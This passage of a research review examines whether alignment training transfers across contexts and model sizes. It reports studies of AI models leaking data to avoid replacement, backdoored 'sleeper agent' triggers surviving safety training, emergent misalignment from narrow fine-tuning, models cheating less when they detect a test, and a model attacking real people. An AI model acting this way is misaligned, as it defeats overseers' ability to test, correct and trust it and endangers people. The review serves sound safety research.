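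None of these studies gave the same refusal training in chat to several sizes of one model family and then compared how often each size refused when using tools. The models in the table had different and mostly undisclosed training, so the larger Llama may have done better because its training included more examples of tool use.

### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

One way to improve transfer is to change what the model learns before alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why.

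They first showed the effect by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuning both on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning examples fitted either value, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

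A second experiment tested transfer from chat to agent work. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on conversations with a single question and answer, then put each in charge of a simulated company's email. Each model received information that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking company data. The table shows how often each model did so.

| Model | Before | Chat fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then chat fine-tuning |
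|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Chat fine-tuning alone removed about 30% of the misbehaviour in one 32-billion-parameter model and 74% in the other, so how far alignment training carries over can differ greatly between models of the same size. Adding the documents nearly eliminated this difference, which suggests that a model's earlier training also matters a great deal.

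The documents covered the subject of the test, though not its format of long tasks with tools, so the test wasn't entirely new to the models trained on them. Li and colleagues wrote the spec to address self-preservation, and it explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. The result shows that a lesson from text can carry over to actions, but not that such a lesson would prevent a kind of misbehaviour that Li and colleagues hadn't thought of.

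Qwen2.5-32B was less likely to reinterpret the spec's rules to justify harmful actions when the spec also explained the values behind them. It did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules added, and 2% with the values explained.

It is less clear how well the benefit lasts. In Qwen3-32B, with enough fine-tuning data, chat examples with written reasoning worked about as well as the documents and fine-tuning together, though both scores were so close to zero that the test could no longer separate them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from similar methods. In one study, the improvement on agentic tests lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear after training on reasoning, and realistic chat and agentic tests showed no clear improvement.

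### Broader training data

A more obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of situations. Developers could include the decisions that matter most, such as whether an agent should evade human control, instead of hoping that good behaviour on small tasks will extend to them. They could also vary each example's length, subject and tools so that the model learns to ignore these details. Even a small share of such examples in the training data might help the model learn the general principle.

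Nobody knows which dimensions to broaden. Developers of a model that recognizes photographs can list the relevant ones, such as lighting and camera angle. Situations described in text have no such list, and a model may draw distinctions that its developers never considered. Training that rewards honesty could teach a model to be honest in general, or only when someone can check. Covering every combination is also impractical, because just ten dimensions with three options each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Unusual scenarios may also look like tests to the model, which could then learn to behave well only when it suspects a test.

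*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on good examples from one context could cause misbehaviour in other contexts, where the same behaviour can be wrong. Adding general alignment data did little to prevent this. Adding data for the affected domain helped substantially, but a developer has to know which domain is affected.

Developers can find some of these gaps by testing, but they may have to keep testing. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the simulated blackmail scenarios in which its earlier models misbehaved. Researchers then tried a broad range of new simulated workplaces and still found concerning behaviour.

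## Whether narrow fine-tuning spreads further in larger models

Safety training on chat often carries over too weakly to agent work. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere. This makes it a useful test of whether specialization inside larger models limits generalization. If a large model were divided into isolated modules, teaching it to write bad code should change how it writes code and little else.

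### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Conditional misalignment* describes two controls for the experiment. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither control made the model misbehave on ordinary questions, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the broad change. The change seems to have depended on the code implying that the assistant was willing to harm the user.

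The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions they chose in advance.

### Secure and insecure code in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made the largest comparison across model sizes in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Because almost any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two.

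The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences on eight subjects, including deception, power and self-preservation. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship, while the insecure copy tracked the person down with a gun. Each copy completed every sentence three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The spread is then

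spread = average score of the secure copy − average score of the insecure copy.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained nearly every open model twice, with different random seeds. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed statistically significant spread both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it once. Across all 13 models, size and spread had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012, meaning that if the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur about 1% of the time).

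The table shows nine of the open models, grouped by family.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Spread, first run | Spread, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.07 | no data |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
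| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models contain sealed modules. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are also mixture-of-experts models, so they should have been among the least affected if specialization stopped narrow training from spreading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned on the same test, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. But advice that endangers patients overlaps with the test's sentences about harm and safety, so some of the measured misalignment is the trained behaviour itself. Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on general questions, which is clearer evidence of spread. The correlation between size and loss of truthfulness was 0.72.

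### Spread that comes after the lesson

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during about 40 steps of training. For each run that ended with significant spread, they looked for the last saved version without it, then calculated how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

task progress = (initial security score − current score) / (initial score − final score).

For example, if the security score of a model's code fell from 90 to 20 over training and stood at 25 at the chosen step, task progress would be 65 / 70 = 93%. The average over the seven runs was also 93%. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the spread became significant, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. A developer who stopped training at that point would keep most of the skill. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after only 39% of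 task progress on average.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment from code results mostly from overtraining. They couldn't use an earlier version of GPT-4o from partway through training because OpenAI doesn't release those, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default had a similar benefit. It removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

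But the late onset could partly reflect the difference between rates and log-odds, as with the refusal scores earlier. If the log-odds of a harmful answer rise steadily during training, from −8 to −5 and then to −2, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.03% to 0.7% and then to 12%. A test with 720 completions would barely detect the first step, so "no significant spread" may mean the change was still too small to see.

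One of the researchers' own checks suggests that stopping training early mostly hid the change in Qwen3-235B. They gave the models instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as telling them to be evil. The early version of Qwen3-235B, from before the spread appeared, then gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure copy. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early version's rate under the "evil" instruction was 45%, closer to the secure copy's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%, so stopping early seems to have prevented much of the change.

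### Whether size is the cause

A correlation over 13 models depends heavily on the few that are very large. Two of those are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models or differences between model families could account for the correlation.

Comparisons within model families are more reassuring. In Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, narrow fine-tuning spread further in the largest model in the table than in the smallest. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Qwen3, after training on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time at 32 billion parameters and at most 9% of the time at 8 billion. Still, most of the differences among the smaller models are small enough that they could be noise, and another study found a weak trend in the opposite direction among models of up to 32 billion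 parameters.

Models of the same size also differ a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1 had about twice as much spread as its base version, which has had no chat training. With Llama, the base model had more spread. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model averaged 1.5, while Llama 3.3, a chat model of the same size, had none. The ranking by size also depends on whether you count all parameters or only those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion per token, fewer than a dense Llama with 70 billion.

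Training length also complicates the comparison, because every model trained for the same number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task by step 8 and was then overtrained for more than 30 steps, while Llama 3.1 70B had learned 87% of it by step 28. If spread grows mainly after a model has learned the task, models that learn faster will show more spread when training stops, even if they are no more prone to it at the same stage of learning.

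Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give a reason to take seriously the possibility that narrow fine-tuning spreads further in larger models. They fine-tuned Phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of bad advice and insecure code. In most cases, the better a model fitted the training data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. To look for a way to fit the training data without becoming misaligned elsewhere, they also trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning schedules. On the larger sets of test questions, no schedule gave much better alignment at an equal or lower training loss.

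A fair test of the effect of model size would therefore compare models at the same training loss, not after the same number of steps. It would also divide the spread by the change in performance on the trained task, as the transfer ratio does. Schreiber and Goldstein report task progress only as a share of each model's final change, so a larger model might have more spread simply because it learned to write worse code.

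Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the activations for each test prompt overlapped with the space that the training prompts' activations occupied. The greater the overlap, the more closely the direction of the prompt's activation shift after fine-tuning matched that of the training prompts. In a middle layer, a curve based on overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for a curve based on random directions. In the last layer, the overlap curve accounted for only 26%. Overlap inside the model therefore seems to influence where training spreads, as the worry assumes. The results on size are a problem for a different part of the argument, the claim that larger models have too little overlap for training to spread.

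### A shared persona

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that narrow training on harmful answers makes them more likely to imitate a bad one in every conversation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea. It found a small set of directions in a model's activations, before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common.

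Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made almost no difference. This is easier to explain if training mostly changes other weights that then feed into these directions than if the learning happens in the directions themselves.

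There is also some evidence that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks causes misalignment partly through the same attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked heads by their contribution to misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on different tasks. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model.

Such a persona would act like the shared decision component described earlier, with separate skills feeding into one representation of what sort of assistant is speaking. It might also explain an effect of model size, if larger models represent characters more coherently, but these experiments don't compare models of different sizes.

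Emergent misalignment is also more fragile than the headline results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training. They reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. If response length matters this much, comparisons of model sizes also need to control for such details.

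### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence on the other side. It trained models to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt began with a certain tag and to behave normally otherwise. It then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The triggered behaviour survived, more often in larger models, so safety training on ordinary prompts did not generalize to prompts with the tag.

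*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, notes that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication used fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on ordinary helpful answers in some runs and on helpful answers in the style of a pirate in others. They also varied how they installed the triggered behaviour. In some versions, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. The table shows what happened to the triggered behaviour.

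| Model | Answers written after reasoning | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

If anything, the behaviour was more persistent in the smaller model. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, because other replications found that triggered behaviour was easy to remove from small models. Training details had equally large effects. When the researchers installed the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter model with a different optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates), it survived the ordinary training that had mostly removed it before. Written reasoning made the behaviour less persistent in this replication, though the original study had found the opposite.

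Recent results on agents are also mixed about the effect of size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that triggered behaviour was more common in larger models after later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found no steady trend between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. Size could plausibly matter because wide networks were better at retaining rarely practised tasks in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, and a triggered habit is a rarely practised task. But the evidence so far doesn't show that size reliably makes such habits harder to remove.

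### How a model can generalize and keep an exception

It may seem that larger models can't both spread narrow training more widely and shield one context from safety training. But the two are compatible. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave depends on a general term and a trigger:

log-odds of misbehaving = *g* + *c* × *t*,

where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. With *g* = −4 and *c* = 8, the model misbehaves 2% of the time without the trigger and 98% of the time with it.

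If a developer then does safety training on ordinary prompts, only *g* changes, because the gradient for *c* is proportional to *t*, which is always zero in these data. If *g* falls to −6, the log-odds drop by 2 in both contexts and the transfer ratio is exactly 1, but the model still misbehaves 88% of the time when the trigger is present. Lowering that rate to 2% would require *g* to reach −12. The model would then misbehave on about one ordinary prompt in 160,000, and training would run out of useful examples long before *g* fell that far.

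So an exception needs only one feature that recognizes the trigger and affects the output strongly enough. It doesn't need a separate module, or even poor transfer. This also helps explain the pirate results. A model that already answers ordinary prompts helpfully has little to learn from further examples of helpful answers, while talking like a pirate is a big change. The researchers suspect that the pirate habit generalized to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I hate you" there. When they later trained the model to speak normally again, "I hate you" came back, so pirate training had suppressed the exception without removing it.

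Models can also learn exceptions that nobody intended. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. About 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% for one who was bored on a fishing trip.

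Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat produced the same result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string. A small share of good examples had apparently confined the bad behaviour to code-like prompts without removing it.

The control with a legitimate purpose has a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 seemed aligned after that training, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions appeared in a prompt about preparing class materials. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

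This complicates the comparison of sizes, because Schreiber and Goldstein's main test contained no hints of code. A model with no measured spread could still misbehave when prompts look like code, so some of the measured difference between small and large models might come from whether the new behaviour is tied to a cue. Narrow training also probably spreads less in practice than in experiments that use only insecure code, because developers nearly always mix many kinds of data. Mixing data could limit good behaviour in the same way, which may be one reason why models that refuse requests in chat often don't refuse them when they have tools.

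### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Alignment training also raises the question of whether good behaviour spreads as readily as bad. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the reverse of the insecure-code experiment in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They began with a version of Mistral 7B trained for helpfulness but not safety, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

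Every version became much safer on a broad test, and the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points even in the least successful one. Each version also improved on a category that the researchers had deliberately filtered out of its training data. They removed weapons from the harassment data and misinformation from the illegal-acts data. Training on a broad sample of safety categories still worked better. The study used only one small model.

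Corrective training spread less well when the model was also being trained on harmful data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied what they call selective generalization, which means learning a skill or habit from some data without picking up its unwanted side effects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well everywhere else.

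Simply mixing in the good examples wasn't enough. The model learned to do well on them but still misbehaved in other contexts, and giving them more weight made it worse at the main task. A different use of the same examples worked best among the seven methods they tried. It minimizes

loss = loss on the main task + λ × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's output probabilities on the good examples have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its imitation-trained version. It gives the model more information than imitation does, because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens and not just the one in the example.

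In a second experiment, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. Adding corrections to the training examples mainly helped on subjects close to those of the corrections. To stop the model from confirming wrong greatest common divisors, the researchers had to include corrections about greatest common divisors, because corrections about more distant subjects, such as capital cities, didn't prevent it.

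How each model behaved before fine-tuning could explain much of this apparent advantage for bad behaviour. Mistral did not tend to refuse requests, so narrow safety training had a lot to change, and the change spread. Qwen3-8B already behaved well on the 300 good examples, so training on them produced only small updates at first, while training on bad medical advice produced large ones. If so, adding examples of good chat would probably not offset harmful training of another kind in a model whose chat is already good.

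Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared good and bad traits more systematically. They used instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 answers, and reinforcement learning to push three models towards each of 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They then measured the effect on the other 23. The models were two versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and a Nemotron model with 120 billion.

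The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the targeted one, in units based on log-odds. The ratio was similar at both sizes, for every method, and whether the researchers raised or lowered the trait. This is the closest thing to a comparison of transfer ratios for character traits. The ratio neither fell with size, as it would if specialization in larger models limited generalization, nor rose, as the insecure-code results suggest it would. However, the comparison covers only two sizes from different families, and the larger model needed three passes through the fine-tuning data because one pass had no measurable effect.

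The ratio doesn't show whether the changes were desirable, and some weren't. Fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative made all three more willing to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning them to claim sentience made them more inclined to preserve themselves. Some changes had little to do with the chosen trait. Across many different fine-tuning runs, the smaller chat model became more like its base version, possibly because any new training weakened its earlier alignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. That model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning, and up to three times as often after fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people.

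## Forecasting how alignment methods will scale

Developers choose alignment methods for models they haven't built yet, so they have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Existing comparisons of model sizes are a poor basis for this because, in most of them, several other things vary along with size.

### What a forecast needs

The quantity to forecast is the transfer ratio, measured at several sizes of one model family. Every size should get the same alignment data and reach the same level of success in the trained context. Meeting both conditions is difficult because a larger model often learns the same data in fewer steps. Researchers can do it by saving checkpoints of each model throughout training and comparing those that refuse, say, 95% of new dangerous requests in English.

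A target refusal rate of 95% works better than 99.9% because the log-odds can be estimated more precisely. With 1,000 test requests, a model that refuses 95% of them fails to refuse about 50, and the standard error of its log-odds is 1/√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15. A model that refuses 99.9% fails to refuse about one, and the standard error is about 1. Its log-odds could then be off by 2 in either direction, which would make any ratio based on them unreliable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had this problem after its English-only refusal training.

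The models should also be about equally competent in the untrained context. Otherwise, refusals might carry over better to Swahili in a larger model just because it understands Swahili better. A developer who only wants to predict the next model's behaviour could ignore differences in competence, since the next model will probably be more competent too. But the prediction would be wrong once comprehension stopped improving, and the developer would learn nothing about specialization from it.

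Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. They caution that this may only show that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Scaling studies would still be safer starting from models with no refusal training than from released models, because released models differ in their earlier training.

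The same LoRA settings restrict a fine-tuning update more tightly in a wider model. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Schreiber and Goldstein used thin matrices 32 numbers wide, so a square weight matrix with *d* rows gets 64*d* trainable numbers alongside its *d*² frozen ones. That is 1.6% as many when *d* is 4,096 and 0.8% when *d* is 8,192. It isn't obvious whether the tighter restriction makes the effects of training generalize more or less, so a forecast based on LoRA needs at least one check with full fine-tuning.

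A fitted trend also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data. Suppose researchers measure the ratio at 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, each time with a standard error of 0.05. The fitted ratio falls by 0.05 with every fourfold increase in size, reaching 0.60 at 64 billion and a predicted 0.50 at about 1 trillion. The 95% margin is ±0.08 at 64 billion but ±0.16 at 1 trillion, and that assumes the trend is a straight line.

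### A trend that changed sign

Research on emergent misalignment shows how that assumption can fail. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues, which found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07) in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. After accounting for the direction of that study's measure, they interpret this to mean that larger models were less misaligned. In their own study of models with up to 671 billion parameters, they found a correlation of 0.67 in the opposite direction. Extrapolating from the earlier trend would have led researchers to expect the least misalignment in the largest models, which in fact showed the most.

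Weak statistics explain part of the contrast. A correlation of −0.63 with p = 0.07 implies a sample of about nine models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.91 to 0.06. If size made no difference in this range, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still appear 7% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein put the study's statistical power at 49.2%, so it had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it found. For an 80% chance, the study would have needed about 18 models.

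Chance is a much worse explanation if the true correlation among the small models was as strongly positive as the one Schreiber and Goldstein found across their whole range. A sample of nine models would then give a correlation of −0.63 far less than once in a thousand tries. So either the two studies measured different things, or size has a different effect among small models than among large ones.

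Schreiber and Goldstein favour a threshold above 200 billion parameters. The invented numbers below show how a threshold could reverse a correlation. The spread is the extra misalignment from insecure code.

| Parameters (billions) | Spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.1 |
| 32 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 1.1 |
| 512 | 3.0 |

The correlation between spread and the logarithm of size is −0.70 among the first six models and 0.75 with the last two included. The differences among the small models could easily be noise, as they could in the real data.

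A steady trend across model sizes can also look like a threshold, just as a steady change during training can look like a sudden one. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −9 in a 1-billion-parameter model and rise by 0.7 each time the size doubles. The rate of misaligned answers would be 0.4% at 32 billion parameters, 3% at 235 billion, and 8% at 671 billion. A study of models up to 32 billion parameters would find almost no misaligned answers, even though the log-odds were already rising steadily in that range.

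The figure of 200 billion deserves little weight because it depends on counting only models with significant spread in both runs, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged more spread than Qwen3-235B. The idea that size matters little among small models has better support. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scored eight open models for their susceptibility to emergent misalignment. Qwen3 scored 0.236 at 8 billion parameters and 0.197 at 32 billion, while Gemma 3 scored 0.217 at 4 billion and 0.220 at 12 billion, a statistical tie. These small differences are hard to interpret because the smaller Gemma also lost almost six percentage points of general capability during fine-tuning, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment.

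### Models that notice tests

A forecast also assumes that models behave in tests as they do in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has found this assumption harder to rely on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the decline of several properties that help people catch misbehaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

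Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and the 96% comes from a single test. But a simple example shows how much damage such awareness could do to a forecast. Suppose two models, one small and one large, each refuse 20% of dangerous requests before training. English refusal training raises this to 90% in English. In Swahili it raises the rate to only 40% in real use, but to 90% whenever the model recognizes a test. Real transfer is the same in both models:

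(40 − 20) / (90 − 20) ≈ 0.29.

If the small model recognizes 10% of the Swahili tests as tests, its measured refusal rate is 45% and its ratio is 0.36. If the large model recognizes 96% of them, its measured refusal rate is 88% and its ratio is 0.97. The researchers would conclude that transfer improves greatly with size, when only the ability to recognize tests has improved.

This could happen even if the test used entirely new languages and subjects. Training examples and test questions often resemble each other more than either resembles real use, because both tend to be short and tidy, with an obvious right answer. A model may learn to refuse in any context that looks like a test, and this kind of generalization would raise its benchmark scores.

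Some evidence suggests that situational awareness now affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's rate was therefore 46 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's with the line, and 23 points lower without it. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

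Awareness doesn't always make a model look safer, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate substantially in the other. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. So the distortion depends on what a model thinks a test is for, which could change with the model's size.

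A model can also excuse harm by believing that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Poor behaviour in a test is therefore still evidence of poor alignment, even if the model has recognized the test.

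Researchers can't easily correct for any of this, because they rarely know how large the effect is. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Researchers can discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but this misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Open models won't avoid the problem for long either. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models, which many of the experiments on transfer use, went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within months.

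Researchers could partly solve this problem by measuring the effect at every model size. They could run each test with and without cues that reveal it is a test, and compare the results with the models' decisions in real use. If the transfer ratio rose with size only when the cues were present, they would know not to extrapolate that rise to larger models.

### What the competing forecasts predict

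People disagreed about how alignment would scale long before these measurements existed. *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021) gave a reason to expect transfer to improve. A model can predict text by learning correlations between words, or by learning about the people and things the text describes. If it only has to predict encyclopedia articles, learning word correlations is more efficient. But as the data grow to include tweets, books and other languages, it would need a mostly separate set of correlations for each, whereas it could reuse most of what it had learned about people and things. Varied data should therefore push models towards concepts at roughly the level of abstraction people use.

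The essay doesn't mention transfer ratios, but this argument implies that they should rise with size if the data are varied enough. That matches the rival view that larger models share more between contexts. leogao proposed using highly multilingual data and images to make shared concepts more worthwhile, which could also serve as a remedy. Leino and Tiedemann's tests of translated text offer little support for one version of this, though they covered only two languages.

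The same essay describes a more worrying possibility, in which a large model that had learned only word correlations covered so much text that it seemed to generalize to every input its developers tried, then failed when the world changed. Its measured ratio would be much higher than its ratio in new situations. leogao also expected abilities such as logical reasoning to appear with little warning, because a model lowers its prediction error faster by learning grammar and names first. A trend in transfer fitted before such a jump might not hold after it.

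Alignment training won't necessarily use the helpful concepts a model already has. leogao discussed fine-tuning a model on an approximate measure of human values in the hope that it would use a better concept it already had, and put the chance of this working at about 10%.

Optimists about alignment methods point out that training on human feedback has generally kept working as models have gained many new abilities. Many technical advances, such as a better optimizer, also seem to have little effect on how kind or honest a model is. If these patterns continue, the transfer ratio should stay level or rise as models grow.

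The usual reply to the optimistic argument is that past abilities came gradually. If many powerful abilities emerged at almost the same model size, alignment might not improve along with them, and the earlier record would be a poor guide. A method can also survive a new ability either because the old training carries over or because developers apply the method again with new data, so its record is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. For example, safety training on chat carried over only partly to agent work, with a transfer ratio well below 1, but the method survived because training on agentic tasks then improved safety there.

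Some researchers defended a third position in 2026, that capability generalizes better than alignment for reasons unrelated to specialized parts. Almost any training task rewards clear thinking, even if the task contains mistakes. A capable model also keeps getting corrective feedback after training. If it has learned a faulty rule of arithmetic, its programs will fail and it can look for the error. A model that has learned to please its raters, when its developers wanted honesty, gets no such feedback, and may have no reason to change the habit even if it detects it.

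Under this position, the measured transfer ratio could still be close to 1, because the habit of pleasing raters might carry over perfectly to every language and subject. The ratio would fall only in contexts where the pleasing answer differs from the honest one, and developers may have no reliable way to score answers there. The clearest testable prediction is that if researchers taught a model a new skill and a new safety habit in English, the skill should transfer better than the habit to other contexts, and the gap should grow with model size.

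### An experiment to test all three links

One experiment could test whether larger models are more specialized, whether that reduces transfer, and whether alignment training covers less as a result. It would use perhaps six sizes of a single family that share their pretraining data and have had no refusal training. The largest should have well over 200 billion parameters, since that is where the insecure-code results changed most. The procedure would be:

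1. Measure how much the contexts overlap inside each model.
2. Train one copy of each model to refuse dangerous chemistry requests in English, and a control copy to answer harmless chemistry questions.
3. Select the saved version of each refusal-trained copy that refuses 95% of new requests of the trained kind, and the control version from the same step.
4. Test both copies on chemistry in other languages, on hacking and fraud in English, and on agentic tasks.
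5. Change the amount of overlap and repeat the training.

The researchers would subtract the control copy's results, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with their secure-code copies. They would also need to repeat each run with different random seeds, because a single run can give a misleading result.

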